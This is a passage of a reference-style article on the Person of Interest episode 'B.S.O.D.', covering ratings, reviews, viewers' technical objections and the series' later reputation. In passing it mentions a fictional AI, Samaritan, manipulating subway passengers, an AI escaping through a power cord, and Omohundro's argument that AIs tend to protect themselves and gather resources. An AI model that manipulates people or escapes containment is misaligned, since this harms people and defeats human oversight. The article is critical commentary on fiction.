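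Finch seems to give his permission in "The Day the World Went Away", after Root's death, when he abandons the rules he has lived by and asks the Machine to help him fight. In ".exe" he prepares to release a virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. The virus needs a spoken password, which the Machine already knows and could have said in an imitation of his voice. Instead, the Machine leaves the choice to Finch, and he activates the virus. This is the best evidence in the series that the Machine would respect human control without a limit forcing it to.

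## How critics and viewers received the episode

The ratings company Nielsen estimated that about 7.35 million people watched "B.S.O.D." the night it premiered on CBS. Most critics praised the episode. Their most common reservation was that it repeated material the series had already covered.

### Audience figures

Nielsen also gave the episode a rating of 1.2 among adults aged 18 to 49, the group advertisers most wanted to reach, meaning that 1.2 per cent of people that age in homes with a television watched it. Among those who had a television on at the time, the figure was 4 per cent.

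| Episode | First shown | Viewers | Rating, adults 18–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Panopticon" (fourth-season premiere) | 23 September 2014 | 10.58 million | 1.7 |
| "YHWH" (fourth-season finale) | 5 May 2015 | 8.18 million | 1.1 |
| "B.S.O.D.", on the night | 3 May 2016 | 7.35 million | 1.2 |
| "B.S.O.D.", after seven days | | 10.11 million | 1.8 |

The audience on the night was nearly a third smaller than for the previous season's premiere, "Panopticon", and about a tenth smaller than for "YHWH", although the rating among younger adults rose slightly. The seven-day audience, which includes people who recorded the episode and watched it within a week, came close to the 10.58 million for "Panopticon", but that figure excludes recordings and would have been higher with them.

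"B.S.O.D." was the third most watched programme on CBS the night it aired, after *NCIS* and *NCIS: New Orleans*. Among adults under 50, it ranked seventh across all the networks.

These numbers cannot have caused the series to end, because its ending had already been announced in March. TVLine reported in June 2026 that money was the reason. Les Moonves, who then ran CBS, said in 2016 that the network only broke even on the series because it had to split the profits with Warner Bros. He added that a programme CBS owned outright would generally get a better time slot. This gives some support to a viewer on MetaFilter who blamed the falling audience on CBS's schedule changes.

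### The flashbacks and the Machine as a character

The scenes from 2006 moved reviewers even though the argument in them was familiar. Alan Sepinwall of Uproxx pointed out that Finch and Root had already talked about how Finch crippled the Machine, so viewers learned little about how it works, but the link to Finch's father affected Sepinwall. Bradley Adams of SpoilerTV also thought the debate was mostly old. Because everyone knew Finch would go through with the erasure, Adams thought the writers were right to work on the audience's feelings instead of trying to surprise them.

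Critics gave Michael Emerson much of the credit. In *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 1 Review*, Church (2016) found the midnight scene surprisingly emotional for a largely one-sided conversation between a man and a computer screen. He thinks flashbacks often fail in other series, such as *Lost* and *Arrow*, but work in this one because they show only moments that define a character. Matt Fowler of IGN called the flashbacks "heartfelt" and gave the episode 8.5 out of 10.

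Doux Reviews gave the episode three and a half out of four. Its reviewer cried at the Machine's last question and seemed surprised to care so much, writing that the Machine's death would have been affecting, "as unbelievable as it sounds". Root's voice-over had made her think the writers might really let the Machine die. She also noticed that Finch calls the Machine "he" when he passes it off to Grace as an employee, and "she" at the end of the episode, which she believed was a first. A viewer on MetaFilter said no other series had brought them close to tears over an AI without a body.

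Tell-Tale TV thought the best part of the episode was the bonds within the team, which it took to include the Machine. It quoted a line in which Finch tells the Machine that he has a talent for "alienating the people I employ" and isn't ready to lose the Machine or Reese. Finch is affectionately calling the Machine an employee, a term he had used ten years earlier, in 2006, to hide what it was.

Writers can make an audience pity almost anything, so viewers' tears are better evidence that the writers were skilled than that a system like the Machine could suffer. Alexa Planje of The A.V. Club, who distrusted the Machine's pleas, also thought the scene was designed to move viewers. She pointed to the close-ups of Finch's head and eyes, which show his resolve weakening.

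### Action and pace

Sepinwall found Root's gunfight in the overturned car particularly impressive. Fowler described the hour as "a long bullet train of action" and liked that Reese, who knows little about computers, works out how to cool the consoles. Sean McKenna of TV Fanatic gave the episode 4.6 out of 5 for its characters, humour and continuing story as well as its action. In *Entertainment Weekly*, Chancellor Agard regretted the end of such a "prescient and intelligent series" and thought the premiere showed that the series would not go quietly.

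Before the broadcast, a review on io9, Gizmodo's science-fiction section, called the premiere "a brilliant hour of television" and found the race to rebuild the Machine as intense as any thriller. Gizmodo Australia also ran the review.

The scene on the subway train impressed people most. Doux Reviews found it terrifying that Samaritan could choose which passengers would act and what to tell them, and compared this to a child playing with a dollhouse. A viewer on MetaFilter named the scene their favourite because the writers had let a superintelligent computer do something clever. Plageman told Gizmodo Australia that the scene reflected a real worry. He said that in 2014 Russian hackers had convinced people that the terrorist group ISIS had blown up a chemical plant in Louisiana.

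Reviewers disagreed about the pace. SpoilerTV found the episode slightly rushed, because the Machine goes from nearly dead to nearly recovered in a single hour. Adams suspected that a season of normal length would have spread this over two episodes, but he thought that might have reduced the tension. Church called the episode "light on story". His one real complaint was about the Samaritan agent who corners Root and then explains the AI's next plan to her. The agent has no reason to tell her, and Church felt the speech made the scene somewhat less tense.

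Planje of The A.V. Club had the opposite worry. She gave the episode a B+ and called it solid, but "very safe" for such an ambitious series. She argued that the writers were still holding back even though they knew they had only a few episodes left. Samaritan had been threatening people in the same ways for several seasons, the team saved the Machine as everyone expected, and Fusco was once again the victim of a conspiracy.

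Both complaints can be right, because the episode races through its events and still leaves the team roughly where it was before "YHWH", hiding in the subway with a Machine that may or may not work. In its defence, most of the consequences come in the next episode, "SNAFU", and viewers had already heard in Root's prologue that the base would fall.

Most of these reviewers had followed the series for years, and some wrote openly as fans, so their scores reflect well how much the premiere satisfied regular viewers but don't reliably predict how newcomers would react. Sepinwall is a partial exception because he gave up on the series early in its run and caught up only in the months before the premiere.

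### The Machine's values in the reviews

Few reviewers asked what kind of AI Finch ought to bring back. Planje, who went furthest, saw the rescue itself as an ethical dilemma: Finch could let a very powerful tool die, or fight for it so that a technology that was coming anyway would at least be in the right hands.

The dilemma was harder in 2006 than in the episode's present, when Samaritan is already running. If the Machine died now, the world would lose only the AI that protects people. Planje comes close to this answer in her review when she concludes that only a force as powerful as the Machine can stop Samaritan. But when she talks about the right hands, she assumes that an AI is as good as the people who control it. Root wants nobody to control the Machine, because she trusts its values.

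Choi (2016), in *#PersonOfInterest [5×01]*, a guest review on a fan site, asked more directly how anyone could build an AI that has no wish to hurt people and can still win a war. She expected Finch and Root to compromise on a Machine strong enough to fight Samaritan and, for Finch's sake, "moral enough to keep humanity's best interest at heart". This was a good prediction of the agreement they reach in "SNAFU". Choi seems to assume that Finch can make the Machine more powerful only by making it less moral.

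In *Person of Interest's Fifth Season Opens with a Bang (Review)*, VGCultureHQ wondered whether the restored Machine would be the one viewers knew. io9 observed that Finch finally seemed to accept that his limits on the Machine were a mistake, and Sepinwall touched on the responsibilities that come with creating a life.

Other reviewers passed over the subject. Doux Reviews quoted the exchange in which Root calls the Machine a reflection of Finch, and TVLine's recap quoted Finch's warning about extinction, but neither discussed the lines. Church and Tell-Tale TV treated the erasure mainly as a story about Finch's regret. This is partly understandable, because Root and Finch argue only briefly and the episode ends before the rebuilt Machine has done anything a reviewer could judge.

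### Objections to the technology

Viewers on MetaFilter examined the rescue more closely than the critics did. One pointed out that a PlayStation 3 has only 256 megabytes of main memory and a processor that would probably not suit the job. 300 consoles would therefore have about 77 gigabytes in total, less than a single large server could hold in 2016. The same viewer asked where the network switches were and how one burst of cold gas could keep the consoles cool permanently. The emergency also looked doubtful, because the processors were at 130 degrees Fahrenheit (54 Celsius) and the viewer said they easily reached 185 (85 Celsius) when running an ordinary game.

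Two others groaned when the characters said the heat was making the consoles overclock, or run faster than their rated speed. Overclocking makes a chip hotter, but a chip that overheats normally slows down. Another viewer complained that the consoles came from a recycling centre, where people send machines that no longer work. Someone replied that the centre was only a front for Bela's black-market business, which would explain why he had working consoles.

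One of the viewers who had groaned also offered a defence, suggesting that the Machine might have overclocked the consoles itself to speed up its decompression, before it had enough processing power to think about cooling. This viewer argued that the series at least tried to get things right, since the team needs hundreds of consoles, has to fetch them and wire them together, and then runs into trouble with power and heat. In another series, the viewer argued, the hacker would have solved everything with a sentence of invented jargon. Even the viewer who listed the most errors was pleased that the writers had picked the PlayStation 3, which people had used for such clusters in real life.

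A reader of Doux Reviews reported that her son, a computer engineer, had found the episode unusually careless about technology. She forgave this because she found the conversation about death and memory so powerful. Her view seems fair, since Finch's reasons for the erasure do not depend on technical details such as how hot a games console gets.

Another viewer counted the Machine's passage through the power cord among the series' sillier ideas. This scene matters a little more because it makes containing an AI look more hopeless than it is. If an AI could leave through any socket, nobody could isolate one, but data can travel over electrical wiring only with suitable equipment at both ends.

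### The series' later reputation

Most writing about *Person of Interest* as a work about AI covers the whole series, and some of it predates "B.S.O.D.". Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher known for arguing that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In *Person of Interest DVD*, Omohundro (2014) announced a discussion with Plageman and Nolan on the future of AI, included on the third-season DVD. He praised the series for exploring the ethics of privacy, security and AI, and for showing what might happen when intelligent systems start to act for themselves and come into conflict.

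Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction* credits the series with exploring what Finch owed to his creation, and dates its full turn to AI to the middle of the third season, when Samaritan comes online. PopMatters ranks it among the most thought-provoking series on television, but makes the serious criticism that the writers never question the Machine's original purpose. PopMatters argues that they assume terrorists would repeatedly attack America without the Machine, and that this weakens their case against mass surveillance.

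Nolan looked back on the series in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). The show was the fifth most watched programme in America in the 2012–13 season, but few critics took it seriously at the time. Nolan said people now talk to him about it more than about almost anything else he has made. He did not claim a gift for prophecy, and said the pieces "were right there if you cared to look at them". He had also consulted people who were building AI, including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders.

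Semafor's list of plot points that now look familiar includes a gunfight over game consoles, wanted for their graphics chips. The article does not name the episode, but the gunfight is Root's escape with Reese in "B.S.O.D."

In the same interview, Nolan discussed memory in AI research in relation to *Westworld*, the series he made next. Its robots, the "hosts", are given small habits and gestures called reveries. These are tied to memories that the hosts' makers thought they had erased, and through them the hosts recover their past and begin to become conscious. Nolan said he had spoken to AI researchers who were basing some of their ideas on the reveries, and that he did not know whether to feel alarmed or flattered. Semafor identifies neither the researchers nor their methods, so it is hard to judge how much they took from him. The hosts' erased memories resemble the erasure in "B.S.O.D.",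 where the Machine does not know Finch a moment after midnight, but Nolan did not make the connection.

The series received more praise on the fifteenth anniversary of its first broadcast, in September 2026. Motamayor (2026), in *15 Years Ago Today*, written for SlashFilm, calls *Person of Interest* one of the best science-fiction series of the 2010s. He describes how a weekly crime drama grew into a cold war between two AIs, and finds its ideas about AI prescient. Wicho (2026), in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos, does not discuss "B.S.O.D." but thinks the series is far more relevant now than when it began. He mentions the use of AI to choose targets in war, and the questions of whether an AI's aims match people's needs and whether it could have free will.

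Wicho regrets that CBS did not order the sixth season the writers had in mind, because the fifth only hints at some of their ideas. According to TVLine, many fans think instead that the series stopped at the right time, and that after Samaritan the writers would have had to invent ever more absurd enemies.
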